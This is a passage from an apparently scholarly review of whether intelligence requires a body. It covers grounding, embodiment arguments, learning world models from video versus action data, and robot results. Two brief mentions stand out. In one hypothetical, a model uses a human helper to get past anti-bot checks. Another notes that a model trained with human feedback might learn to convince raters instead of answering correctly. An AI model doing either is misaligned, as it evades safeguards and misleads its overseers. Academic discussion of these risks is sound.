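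The workspace was useful for this task but not necessary. The ordinary Dreamer learned more slowly and failed when it lost an input, but with both inputs it ended with a slightly higher return than the version with the workspace.

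## The arguments that intelligence needs a body

The theorems about competent agents assume that an agent acts, but not that it has a body. The arguments for a body come from robotics, philosophy and psychology, and most are older than the agents described so far. Some defenders say a body lets an agent use its surroundings in place of an internal model, while others say it gives words their meaning or gives the agent something to care about.

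### Looking instead of modelling

In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had no central model of their surroundings. Each robot consisted of parts that worked in parallel, and every part connected perception directly to action (Brooks, 1991, *Intelligence Without Representation*). One part might make the robot wander, while another stopped it before it hit an obstacle. The robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

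The argument that Brooks built on them runs roughly as follows:

1. Building an internal model from the senses, keeping it current and reasoning with it is slow and prone to error.
2. In most activities, an agent can get the information it needs by looking at the right part of the world at the right moment.
3. So most intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world can serve as its own model.
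4. Simplified worlds leave out the difficulties that intelligence has to deal with, so researchers should build complete robots for real surroundings.

Steps 1 to 3 count against world models, and only step 4 is an argument for a physical body. An agent that looks instead of remembering needs something to look at, but that could be a video game. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) treats situatedness and embodiment as separate cornerstones of the approach. Situatedness roughly means dealing with the surroundings directly instead of through a description of them, which is close to interaction.

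Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, agrees that a surprising amount of behaviour works this way. Someone doing a jigsaw can see whether a piece fits, and a correct piece never gets in the way of a later one. But a host making tea for guests has to work out how many cups and biscuits to bring and how to arrange them so that they survive the trip to the parlour, and can't do either just by looking at the tray. Kirsh's other examples include dealing with people, whose behaviour one has to predict, and taking precautions against dangers still out of sight. The maze with a sign at its entrance is a very simple task of this kind.

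*Intelligence without Robots*, another reply to Brooks, rejects step 4. It proposes studying agents in real software, such as operating systems and databases. These agents still have to plan with incomplete information and mix planning with acting, but the experiments take less money, effort and expertise than robot experiments. If this is right, step 4 supports only the need for interaction with an environment that nobody has simplified for the experiment.

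Brooks's view implies that a learned world model should add little when the agent can observe its surroundings directly. Some results fit this. DreamerV3 acts without planning ahead, and MuZero lost little on most tasks when it stopped searching after training. However, DreamerV3 learned its quick reactions inside a world model, and the model-free agents in the same comparison found no diamonds in Minecraft. Engineers designed the reactions of Brooks's robots, but an agent that has to learn its own may need a model to practise in, even if it never uses one while acting.

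It is also unclear how far Brooks did away with internal representations. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and differ from it in lacking central control.

### Getting out of the dictionary

Suppose someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unknown characters. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to pose the symbol grounding problem, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) revisits. Harnad argued that a program with only symbols is in the same position. It can relate its symbols to each other but not to the things they stand for, so its output has meaning only for the people who read it. For the symbols to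 have meaning in themselves, the program needs a connection to the world that isn't made of more symbols.

Harnad's solution was to tie basic words to sensory representations, with neural networks learning to pick out horses or stripes. Someone who can recognize both can then recognize a zebra the first time they see one, from the description "a horse with stripes". So people can learn most words without direct contact with the things they name. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) makes the same point with graph theory. Because dictionary definitions are circular, a learner has to get a core set of words from outside the dictionary, but can then learn all the others from definitions.

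This is an argument for senses, and a fixed camera is a kind of sense. The philosopher John Searle, whose work Harnad built on, didn't think even senses would help. In his thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following rules about the shapes of the characters. According to *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), Searle held that adding cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese". If he was right, giving the program a robot body wouldn't help either.

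Coelho Mollo and Millière offer the best reply to Harnad. They point out that tying the word "dog" to an internal image of a dog connects one representation to another, and leaves open what connects the image to dogs. On their account, a representation refers to something in the world when it carries information that traces back causally to that thing, and the system has learned to use it for a task in which success depends on how the world is.

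The causal link can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they heard of it from others. Language models get the same kind of link from human writing. To meet the other condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on training with human feedback, in which raters reward truthful answers. This step is open to doubt, because raters can reward only what they believe is true, and a model might learn to convince them instead of to answer correctly.

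The two conditions also help in judging systems that have bodies. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot doesn't give the language model's words reference, because the success or failure of its movements never changes the model. By contrast, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept reference in an agent that existed only in a simulated room. The agent looked at unfamiliar objects, received names for them such as "dax", and earned rewards for carrying out instructions like "pick up a dax". They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

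DreamerV3 resembles the agent in the simulated room. Its images come from Minecraft, and its predictions and actions are tested against the game, so there is good reason to think its latent state is about Minecraft. Harnad's own version of the argument favours world models that learn from images over those that learn from text. Yet the text-based Qwen-AgentWorld was also useful for practice, and its records of how environments had responded to actions connected it indirectly to those environments.

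### Concepts made from sensing and moving

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that thought grows out of repeated patterns of perceiving and moving. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued that if concepts are abstract symbols, something has to turn perceptions into those symbols, and nobody had explained how. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) lists this "transduction problem" next to Harnad's. Barsalou avoided it by proposing that concepts consist of perceptual material. On this view, the concept of football is made up partly of what it is like to kick a ball, see the pitch and hear the ball being struck. A system that has never sensed or moved would lack the concept, or have only a poor substitute for it.

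*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) examines embodiment as one of 23 things that general intelligence may need. People talk about understanding as grasping and about more as higher, which suggests that abstract concepts borrow from bodily ones. Bakshi considers embodiment well supported by cognitive science and developmental psychology, but more contested than grounding. Bakshi thinks the claim that no system without a body could be generally intelligent goes beyond the evidence, leaving the moderate claim that a body provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot.

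Some of the support for even this claim is weak. Bakshi acknowledges that human intelligence is the only general intelligence researchers have been able to study. How human concepts develop doesn't tell us whether they could develop differently. Bakshi also draws on law, where concepts such as assault presuppose someone with a body, but this is evidence about whom the law was written for and has little bearing on how anyone thinks.

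Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence on the other side. In experiments, language models and image models arranged their internal representations in similar ways, and the similarity grew with model size. A linear mapping from an image model into a language model was often enough to produce accurate captions. Text therefore carries at least part of the structure that vision provides. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that similar structure is enough for reference, but it is evidence against Barsalou's argument, which is about what a concept contains.

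The argument is about sensing and moving, so a simulated body would satisfy it to the extent that the simulation is rich. It gives reason to expect that agents with different bodies will learn different world models, and that a model trained on text will have gaps where touch and movement matter. It doesn't count against the Dreamer agents, whose models learn from images and actions. It is more of a problem for robots controlled by language models. As Bakshi notes, these robots get most of their concepts from text and web images and only then learn to move, which is the reverse of how a child develops.

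### Something to lose

The neurologist Antonio Damasio connects intelligence with staying alive. To choose between options, an agent has to value some results more than others. Damasio argues that in humans these values depend on signals from the body, which has to keep conditions such as its temperature and energy within narrow limits. As evidence, Bakshi describes patients who have lost access to such signals and make systematically poor decisions, even though they can still reason logically. If all valuing works this way, a program without a living body has nothing to guide its choices.

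The patients show that the human brain relies on the body's signals, but not that a differently built agent would have to. Ma and Narayanan add that even if all known intelligent beings are organisms, it doesn't follow that intelligence requires an organism. They regard survival as a difficult goal that an organism has to pursue for a long time in a changing world, and they expect that a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment would also work.

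The regulation that Damasio describes is easy to write as a reward. Suppose an agent has an energy level $e$ that should stay near 50, and each action changes it to $e'$. The reward could be

$$r = |e - 50| - |e' - 50|$$

A meal that adds 10 units then earns a reward of 10 when the agent's energy is at 20, and a penalty of 10 when it is already at 50. The value of eating depends on the agent's own condition, as it does with hunger, but $e$ can be a robot's battery charge or a number in a game.

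Damasio's argument therefore supports physical embodiment only if a real danger of dying has an effect that a number can't have. That danger may affect whether an agent truly cares about anything, but it is hard to see why it would change how well the agent performs. The argument is still useful for world models because it implies that an agent with needs must predict its own condition as well as its surroundings. The value of a meal, for example, depends on how hungry the agent will be.

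### What text leaves out

LeCun doesn't expect language models to lead to real intelligence, because the physical world is continuous and noisy and text carries too little of it. The sentence "the cup fell off the table", for example, leaves out the cup's path, the sound it made and where the pieces went. In July 2026, LeCun argued at a conference in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He considers language models useful and good at handling sequences of symbols, but his new company, AMI, is developing world models instead.

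In LeCun's argument, a child learns by watching, which requires eyes but not hands. A program that learns from video recordings would also satisfy the argument, so it supports learning from rich sensory data but none of the three kinds of embodiment. If LeCun is right, a world model trained on video should correctly predict physical events that a model trained on text gets wrong.

The amount of data a child takes in is weak evidence for this, because a large amount of data can contain nothing to learn, as television static does. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, also object to requiring a world model for reasoning, because they think this confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. Mathematics, logic and many puzzles have explicit rules and require no experience of the physical world, and a system can learn a good deal about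 the world's structure from language. But they accept that world models are often critical for robust performance in embodied settings, so their disagreement with LeCun is mainly about what to call reasoning.

Ma and Narayanan respond to a similar objection, that digital signals are too coarse to capture a continuous world. They cite the sampling theorem, under which regular samples can capture a continuous signal without loss if they are frequent enough. For example, if nothing in a signal varies faster than 10 times per second, a little over 20 samples per second are enough to reconstruct it exactly. This is a good defence of cameras and microphones but not of text, because writers don't sample the world at regular intervals and often leave out what seems obvious to them. Ma and Narayanan also suggest combining text with other kinds of input, which brings them close to LeCun's position.

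### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan go beyond these separate replies and argue for a general conclusion. They define intelligence as having four properties and ask what each one requires.

| Property | What it requires | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | grounding | symbols alone give no reason to prefer one state to another |
| Prediction | neither grounding nor interaction | language models predict text from its statistics |
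| Understanding of causes | grounding and interaction | an agent has to find out what its own actions change |
| Learning from experience | grounding and interaction | an agent needs feedback on its results and the chance to try again |

None of the four properties requires presence in the physical world, so they conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. To show how the properties could combine, they imagine a language model that works on the internet, keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It could sell code fixes or data processing, and drop whatever pays badly. A human helper transfers the money and gets the model past checks that block bots, but acts only on the model's instructions. The example therefore still relies partly on a body, since the helper steps in where a website requires a person.

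The argument depends mostly on how intelligence is defined. Ma and Narayanan argue that an agent with all four properties satisfies each of five published definitions. Under one of these, intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". If that range includes kitchens and building sites, an agent that can act only online falls short, even if it has all four properties. Ma and Narayanan avoid this problem by treating intelligence as mastery of one's own environment, so an agent in a digital environment doesn't need physical intuition. But under that definition, the choice of environment determines whether intelligence needs a body.

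Another of the five definitions, by the AI researcher François Chollet, equates intelligence with how efficiently a learner turns experience into new skills. Ma and Narayanan concede that learning physical intuition without a body would be extremely inefficient. By Chollet's definition, an agent that learned this way would be less intelligent, at least in physical skills. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other interpretations of their terms could lead to other conclusions.

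Their argument is also stronger against the need for a body than for the need for grounding. They argue that the four properties are enough for intelligence, so if an agent can have all four without a body, intelligence doesn't require one. But they don't show that grounding is necessary, because they don't rule out an ungrounded system that is intelligent without these properties.

The meaning of "prediction" also changes. In the main argument it means continuing a signal such as text, but in the comparison with published definitions it means predicting future states from actions. Only the second meaning describes what a world model does, and the corridor model that learned from an expert's recordings could continue a signal without predicting the effects of actions. Learning those effects takes data in which actions vary, but an agent doesn't need a body to get such data.

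For world models, the argument implies that an agent can learn a good model of any consistent environment it can act in. An agent that works in a database could know the database as well as a robot knows a kitchen, but that knowledge wouldn't necessarily enable it to work in a kitchen.

Ma and Narayanan cite systems that have learned concepts such as gravity from images alone as evidence that physical intuition does not require a body. They concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire it, and they expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems because it is hard to build a digital environment that is both complex and consistent. Both concessions concern practical difficulty, which depends on how good simulators and video models become.

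## Learning by watching and learning by acting

LeCun describes a child who learns about the world mainly by watching it, while Ma and Narayanan hold that an agent has to interact with its environment to understand causes. The disagreement matters in practice to developers of world models because the internet has millions of hours of video, but almost none of it includes a record of the actions behind it, and recordings that pair video with actions are scarce and expensive.

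### Why watching can mislead

Suppose a platform in a video game is within reach 30% of the time. An expert jumps only then and lands 95% of the jumps. A world model learns from recordings of the expert, but the recorded images are smaller than the expert's screen and leave out the platform. Every jump in the data had a platform nearby, so the model predicts a 95% chance of landing for any jump. An agent that jumps at random moments will land only 28.5% of its jumps.

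Both figures are averages over the two possible situations $p$, with a platform and without one, but they weight the situations differently:

$$P(\text{land} \mid \text{jump}) = \sum_p P(\text{land} \mid \text{jump}, p)\, P(p \mid \text{jump}) = 0.95 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 0.95$$

$$P(\text{land} \mid do(\text{jump})) = \sum_p P(\text{land} \mid \text{jump}, p)\, P(p) = 0.95 \times 0.3 + 0 \times 0.7 = 0.285$$

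Here $do(\text{jump})$ means jumping regardless of the situation. The platform is a confounder because it affects both the expert's choice and the result. More recordings of the same expert wouldn't help, since the expert does land 95% of the time. An agent that practised inside this model would learn to jump everywhere.

Recordings can be enough if the model observes the platform, because it can then make a separate prediction for each situation. But if the expert always waits for a platform before jumping, the recordings don't show what happens when someone jumps without one. Recordings are also enough if the jumps don't depend on the platform, for instance because a beginner presses buttons at random. The model then learns the correct 28.5% without observing the platform.

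A few mistakes by the expert don't fix the problem for a model that can't see the platform. If the expert also jumps 10% of the time when there is no platform, jumps happen at 37% of all moments and landings at 28.5%, so the model predicts that a jump will land with probability 0.285/0.37, or about 77%. A model that sees the platform can learn from those mistakes, because they supply the missing examples of jumps with no platform.

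An agent's own play has an advantage over human play as training data. DreamerV3's actor chooses actions from the world model's latent state, so it can't act on information that the model lacks. Human players can act on such information even when they see the same screen as the model. For example, a Minecraft player may remember from ten minutes ago that a certain cave contains iron and walk straight to it. A model trained on that play with a memory of 9.6 seconds could then overestimate how often walking into a cave leads to iron.

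### Two kittens in a carousel

Psychologists have asked a similar question about animals. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. In each pair, one kitten walked and pulled the other along, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then placed the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides, while the carried kittens showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that animals need to move themselves to develop such visual skills.

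In world-model terms, the carried kitten received video without action labels, because its own steps didn't cause the changes in its view. Brain recordings suggest that animals learn the link between their movement and what they see. According to *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, the visual cortex normally responds strongly when movement and view don't match. Mice raised without any link between the two lack this response until they first experience that link.

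*Rediscovering Richard Held* recounts that other researchers had trouble replicating the kitten experiment. In 1988, Walk and colleagues suggested that the carried kittens had just paid less attention. They gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others operate a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to recognize the drop although they never walked, but kittens with nothing to hold their attention did not. The go-cart kittens were acting in a way, so the kittens that watched cars are better evidence against Held and Hein's conclusion.

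An earlier follow-up by Hein and colleagues supports the original conclusion. Each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. It later passed the test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, so riding had not just made it generally timid. But it may have paid less attention while riding, which could also explain the difference.

Studies of people conflict in the same way. Held found that people wearing prisms that shifted their view learned to correct for the shift if they walked around, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Other studies found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people could adapt without moving. The psychologist Irving Rock concluded that moving oneself matters "only because it allows for certain kinds of information to be registered". If Rock is right, a learner that can get the same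 information another way doesn't need to move.

### Minecraft with most of the actions missing

Hafner and colleagues tested how much action data Dreamer 4's world model needs. They trained it on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but included the players' key presses and mouse movements for only some of those hours, using a placeholder for an unknown action in the rest. A known action narrowed down what could come next, while with the placeholder the model had to allow for anything the player might do.

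Each model then predicted 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, from the actions in recordings it had not trained on. The table compares these predictions with the real video using PSNR, which is based on the average error per pixel, and SSIM, which compares local patterns of light and dark. Scores are scaled so that a model trained without any actions gets 0% and one trained with all of them gets 100%.

| Actions available in training | PSNR | SSIM |
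|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Only those from the Overworld, tested in the Nether and the End | 76% | 80% |

Ten hours is only 0.4% of the recordings. The labelled hours also came from the beginning of the dataset, so they covered fewer players and worlds than a random selection would have.

In the last row, the model had seen two of Minecraft's three dimensions, the Nether and the End, only in video without actions. It still predicted fairly well what a player's actions would do there. Since the keys work the same way in all three dimensions, this shows that the model can apply familiar controls to scenery it has seen only in video, but not that it can handle new controls.

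These scores measure how similar the images are over less than a second. A model can score well and still make an error that matters to the agent, as when one left the small white target out of its drawing.

### From internet video to a robot arm

Unlike Dreamer 4, whose labelled and unlabelled videos came from the same game, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) used labelled and unlabelled videos from very different sources. The researchers first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video without action labels. They hid parts of each clip, and the network learned to predict a compact description of the hidden parts instead of their pixels.

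They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, the predictor, on just under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. People in other laboratories had steered the arm by remote control, and the recordings included failures as well as successes. Each action is seven numbers describing how the gripper's position, orientation and opening changed from one frame to the next. The predictor learned how these actions change the encoder's description of the scene.

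To give the finished system, V-JEPA 2-AC, a task, someone shows it a picture of the goal. It then looks for the actions $a$ that minimize

$$\mathcal E(a) = \lVert P(a;\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

where $z$ and $z_{\text{goal}}$ describe the current image and the goal image, $s$ is the state of the gripper, and $P$ is the predicted description after the actions. In the tests, the planner sampled 800 possible actions, sampled again around the best ones, and repeated this for ten rounds. The arm carried out the result, and the system looked at the scene and planned again. Each action took 16 seconds to plan.

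The table gives success rates averaged over two laboratories, with ten attempts per task in each laboratory. The comparison system, Octo, learned by imitation, first from over a million robot recordings and then from the collection that the 62 hours came from.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
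| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The training data included nothing from either laboratory, so V-JEPA 2-AC had no experience with the particular arms it controlled, although they were the same kind of arm as in the recordings.

Training on more video does not guarantee better control. Assran and colleagues also tested Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video before it learned from the robot recordings. It failed every attempt to pick up and place an object. Its slowness may explain part of the gap, since it needed four minutes to plan each action even though it compared only a tenth as many possibilities per round.

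V-JEPA 2-AC also relied on human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, people gave it pictures of two intermediate goals as well as the final one. They tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. The base of the robot is often out of view, so the model has to infer from the image which direction a command refers to. In one test, the movement it rated best went in the right direction but only about half as far as it should have.

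Two successors appeared in October 2026. *RoboJEPA* (2026) also keeps the encoder frozen and focuses on the predictor. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) instead trains the latent state and the predictions together with a policy that proposes actions for the planner to compare. LeWAM succeeded in 89.7% of attempts at tasks with a lot of physical contact, compared with 28.6% for earlier models of this type. On long tasks, it succeeded in 46.2%, compared with 10.9%. The design of the model and planner may therefore have limited the earlier systems as much as a lack of action data did.

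### Inferring the missing actions

A network can also infer actions from video. OpenAI trained one on the paid Minecraft players' recordings to recognize which keys a player pressed, then used it to label the web video that its earlier agent imitated. This works because the people in those videos used the same controls. But a video of someone cooking doesn't correspond to any particular robot commands.

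Latent actions are one way around this problem. One network compresses the change between two frames into a short code, and the world model learns to predict the second frame from the first frame and the code. The code has to be restricted, because otherwise it could contain the second frame.

*DreamDojo* (2026) used this method to pretrain a robot world model on videos of people. Training on the videos without any actions helped only slightly, while latent actions brought the model much closer to one trained on real action labels. Unlabelled video probably helped Dreamer 4 more because it showed the same game from the same viewpoint. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), from Meta, used the method on a wide range of ordinary videos. The researchers then trained a small controller to translate known commands into latent actions, and the system planned about as well as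 models trained on labelled actions.

Latent actions don't solve the problem of confounding. A network could recognize every jump the expert makes in the platform game, but the expert would still have jumped only when a platform was nearby.

### What a child's video can teach

The most direct test of LeCun's comparison uses video from children. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of video, about three months of waking life, from head cameras worn by 34 young children. They trained another version on 132 hours of video from a single child. Neither version received any information about actions.

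The network sees one frame and a random 10% of another frame from less than half a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like, and the fragments of the second show how they have moved. After training, the researchers can use edits to the image in place of actions, to test what would happen if part of the scene moved. For instance, they shift a small patch of a cup and let the network complete the image. If the rest of the cup moves and the table stays still, the moving pixels belong to the cup.

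The network judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, using two views of each scene. It was almost always right on most parts of a test in which a hand pushes or lifts objects. The version trained on one child's videos did about as well on most tasks. A model trained on the same children's videos with V-JEPA 2's method did worse on the hand test, so the training objective matters as well as the data.

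The hand test is fairly easy because the network is given where the hand will go, and a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the unchanged first frame is. Editing an image also differs from acting. If the cup moved in the videos only when a hand was holding it, the network could move a hand along with the cup. Aw and colleagues call their method approximate causal inference and leave learning a policy to future work.

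The network is in much the same position as the carried kitten, yet it can judge depth. The comparison is imperfect because people wrote the procedure that extracts depth judgements from the network, while the kitten had to use what it saw to guide its own steps. The children also moved around and chose what to look at, so their actions shaped the videos even though the network had no record of those actions.

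### Learning to experiment by imitation

Recordings can also teach an agent how to find causes for itself. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent purely by imitation in a small artificial world with five variables, A to E, whose effects on one another change in every episode. The expert it imitates first sets each variable in turn and observes the effect on the others. The expert then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and changes whichever variable will help most.

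D never influenced E in the training data, but in one test, changing D was the best way to increase E. The agent discovered this through its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. It could learn to experiment from recordings because they showed someone experimenting. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the data in a scientific paper are still experimental when someone else reads them.

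The agent still had to act during the test. Agents that could only watch the variables change did much worse, though better than agents that skipped this phase. The training data also had to be varied. The agent coped well with new patterns of influence when training drew on 1,277 patterns, less well with 428, and poorly with 195.

Explanations can make up for recordings that leave the cause unclear. In another game, the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the agent couldn't tell which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape. After seeing four written examples, a language model trained only on text could apply an experimental strategy to a feature that hadn't mattered in any of them, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

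These worlds are very small. Lampinen and colleagues also stress that learning by acting is often more efficient, and they expect agents that train this way to learn more reliable strategies.

### How much action data, and whose

About 100 hours of recorded actions were enough for good short predictions in Minecraft, and 62 hours were enough for simple tasks with a robot arm. Both models had also learned from far more video without recorded actions, and the controls stayed the same. A different kind of arm or a longer task could require more hours of recorded actions.

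The kind of experience a model learns from can matter more than the amount. In the platform game, a model that can't see the platform will still predict a 95% chance of landing after a thousand hours of expert play, but ten jumps at random moments would almost certainly expose the error. There is a 96% chance that the agent would land five or fewer of them. If the model were right, this would happen in only about one in 16,000 sets of ten jumps.

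A world model can learn from actions that someone else took. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of paid players, and V-JEPA 2-AC from recordings of robot arms that people steered. But the recorded actions have to correspond to the agent's controls, and the data must either include whatever influenced the actions or contain actions that varied independently of those influences. An agent's own actions usually meet these conditions. They also show what happens in the situations its policy leads to, and a curious agent can choose actions that fill gaps in its model.

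New experiments are strictly necessary when causal relationships change from one episode to the next and nothing the agent can observe reveals the change. Recordings of earlier episodes can't show whether D influences E in the current one, so someone has to change D and see what happens to E. If nobody else does, the agent must, which requires interaction but not necessarily a body.

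## What a physical or simulated body adds

An agent that runs its own experiments needs some way to act, but a keyboard may be enough. To test whether a body adds anything more, researchers can keep the learning method the same and change the agent's viewpoint, shape or senses. The clearest experiments of this kind use simulated bodies and model-free agents, so their results apply more to learning in general than to world models.

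### Seeing from where the agent stands

In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) gave one agent design the same task in two worlds. One was a three-dimensional room that the agent saw in first person, and the other was a nine-by-nine grid that it saw from above, with itself in view. In both worlds, the agent learned to pick up ten objects and to put three of them on a bed. The test was to put the other seven on the bed, which it had never done in training.

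| What the agent saw | Correct in training | Correct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Grid from above, fixed view | 99% | 40% |
| Grid from above, view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| Three-dimensional room, first person | 99% | 63% |

Centring the view closed most of the gap between the grid and the room. The agent in the second row saw only the 25 squares around it, so it also had to remember what was out of sight, and that need for memory might have been what helped. Hill and colleagues tested this with a centred view that always showed the whole grid. The agent got 64% of the test right, so the benefit came from the centring.

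A likely reason is that a centred view makes similar situations look similar. In the fixed view, "the bed is one square to my right" can appear in 72 parts of the image, since each of the nine rows has eight such pairs of squares. In the centred view it always appears in the same part, so the agent can more easily reuse what it learns there about one object with another. But the agent had no more of a body in the second row of the table than in the first, since it was a white square in both and a programmer had changed only how the picture scrolled.

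Hill and colleagues also tested the effect of moving around. A classifier received a still image of two objects with an instruction such as "find a red ball", and answered left or right. An agent with almost the same network received the same instructions but had to walk to the object. The classifier was right 80% of the time and the agent 100% on combinations of colour and shape that neither had seen in training. Hill and colleagues attribute this to the many views of each object that the agent gets while approaching it. That is plausible, but the agent also learned from rewards while the classifier learned from correct answers. The experiment also had no third learner that watched recordings of the agent's walks, which would have been the equivalent of the carried kittens in the carousel, so we can't tell from this result whether the agent had to do the walking itself.

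More varied experience helped even when the body and viewpoint stayed the same. In the three-dimensional room, Hill and colleagues trained agents to follow instructions such as "find something that is not a box" and then tested them on new objects. When the negative training instructions covered six objects, the agents got 40% right, below the 50% expected from guessing between two objects. When the instructions covered 100 objects, they got 78% right.

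### Bodies that are easier to control

An agent's shape can also reduce how much it has to learn. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) evolved simulated bodies while keeping the learning algorithm, PPO, the same. Each run began with 576 random bodies made of a head and jointed limbs. Each body had its own new neural network, which learned to control it over five million steps. The program then repeatedly picked four bodies at random, copied the best performer and altered the copy, for instance by adding or lengthening a limb. The copy inherited its parent's shape but nothing its parent had learned. A run covered about 4,000 bodies and ten generations.

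Within those ten generations, the time the best bodies needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half, even though the program selected bodies only for their performance at the end of training, not for how fast they learned. Gupta and colleagues suggest that stability and energy efficiency explain both the faster learning and the better final performance. Bodies that used less energy learned faster and performed better at the end of training, though this is a correlation.

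Each body evolved in a world with flat ground, rough ground, or rough ground and a box to push. Gupta and colleagues took the ten best bodies from each of these three worlds and trained new controllers for them on eight other tasks, such as climbing a slope or handling a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing world did better than those from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. The differences were larger when the controllers had only a fifth as much practice.

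Gupta and colleagues call this property morphological intelligence. The name is broader than the evidence, because all eight tasks involve moving a body or pushing something with it. A child learns to ride a tricycle sooner than a bicycle because a tricycle stays upright by itself, but that stability wouldn't help the child learn arithmetic. The search for good bodies also took 20 billion training steps (4,000 bodies at five million steps each), so it is worthwhile only if many agents use the result.

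*Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021) describes a similar effect in simulated robots that learn to walk. The speed a robot gained by learning grew steadily over the generations, as the robots evolved big bodies with a few long limbs. However, measuring the absolute gain in speed favours bodies that are already fast before learning. If learning doubles every robot's speed, a robot that starts at 1 gains 1 and a robot that starts at 3 gains 3, even though both improve by the same proportion.

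### World models on real robots

A robot's world model has to cover the robot as well as its surroundings. If an engineer fits a robot with a gripper ten centimetres longer, a command that used to stop the gripper just short of a cup will now knock the cup over. The part of a world model that predicts how the agent's own body responds to commands is called a self-model. It need not be separate from the rest of the world model, since an agent like DreamerV3 learns how its body moves and how the rest of the scene behaves in the same network, from the same experience.

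In a simulator, engineers write the model of the body by hand, and a policy trained there can fail on the real robot where that model is wrong. DayDreamer (2022) avoided this by training real robots with a world model and no simulator. It used the same kind of recurrent world model as the Dreamer agents, according to *A Step Toward World Models*, a 2025 survey by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues. *Embodied Intelligence Through World Models* credits the efficiency and robustness of such algorithms with making it possible to train robots from scratch in the physical world. Efficiency matters because a real robot can't run faster than real time.

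DayDreamer shows that a body can supply all the data a robot's world model needs. Later systems also use data from other sources, as V-JEPA 2-AC did with internet video.

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether robots need to learn a world model at all, given the resources this takes. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, often without explicitly predicting what will happen next. So a good result from such a robot is evidence about training on robot data, but provides little evidence about explicit world models.

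*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents one of the strongest models of this type, from Google DeepMind. Success rose from 0% with an earlier model to 93% at closing the lid of a toolbox, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan (智东西, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, 2026). The best-known figure is a 96% success rate in a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot took metal brackets from bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed.

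That figure is hard to interpret because Google did not disclose the number of trials or the length of each task, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes. If 96% is the success rate for a single bracket, the robot would complete a set of ten without a mistake only about two times in three, since $0.96^{10} \approx 0.66$. Two models also shared the work, with Gemini Robotics ER keeping track of the overall job and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moving the arms and hands.

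A model that has learned from many robots may need little extra data for a new body. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that an on-device model from the previous generation could adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data.

### Touch, depth and feedback

People rely on touch to put a key in a lock, but the company Physical Intelligence has had robots do this, and spread peanut butter, with cameras alone. In Scientific American's interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of tests for these robots recalls expecting both tasks to require force sensing before he learned of the company's work. To train a robot this way, people usually steer it through a task hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings.

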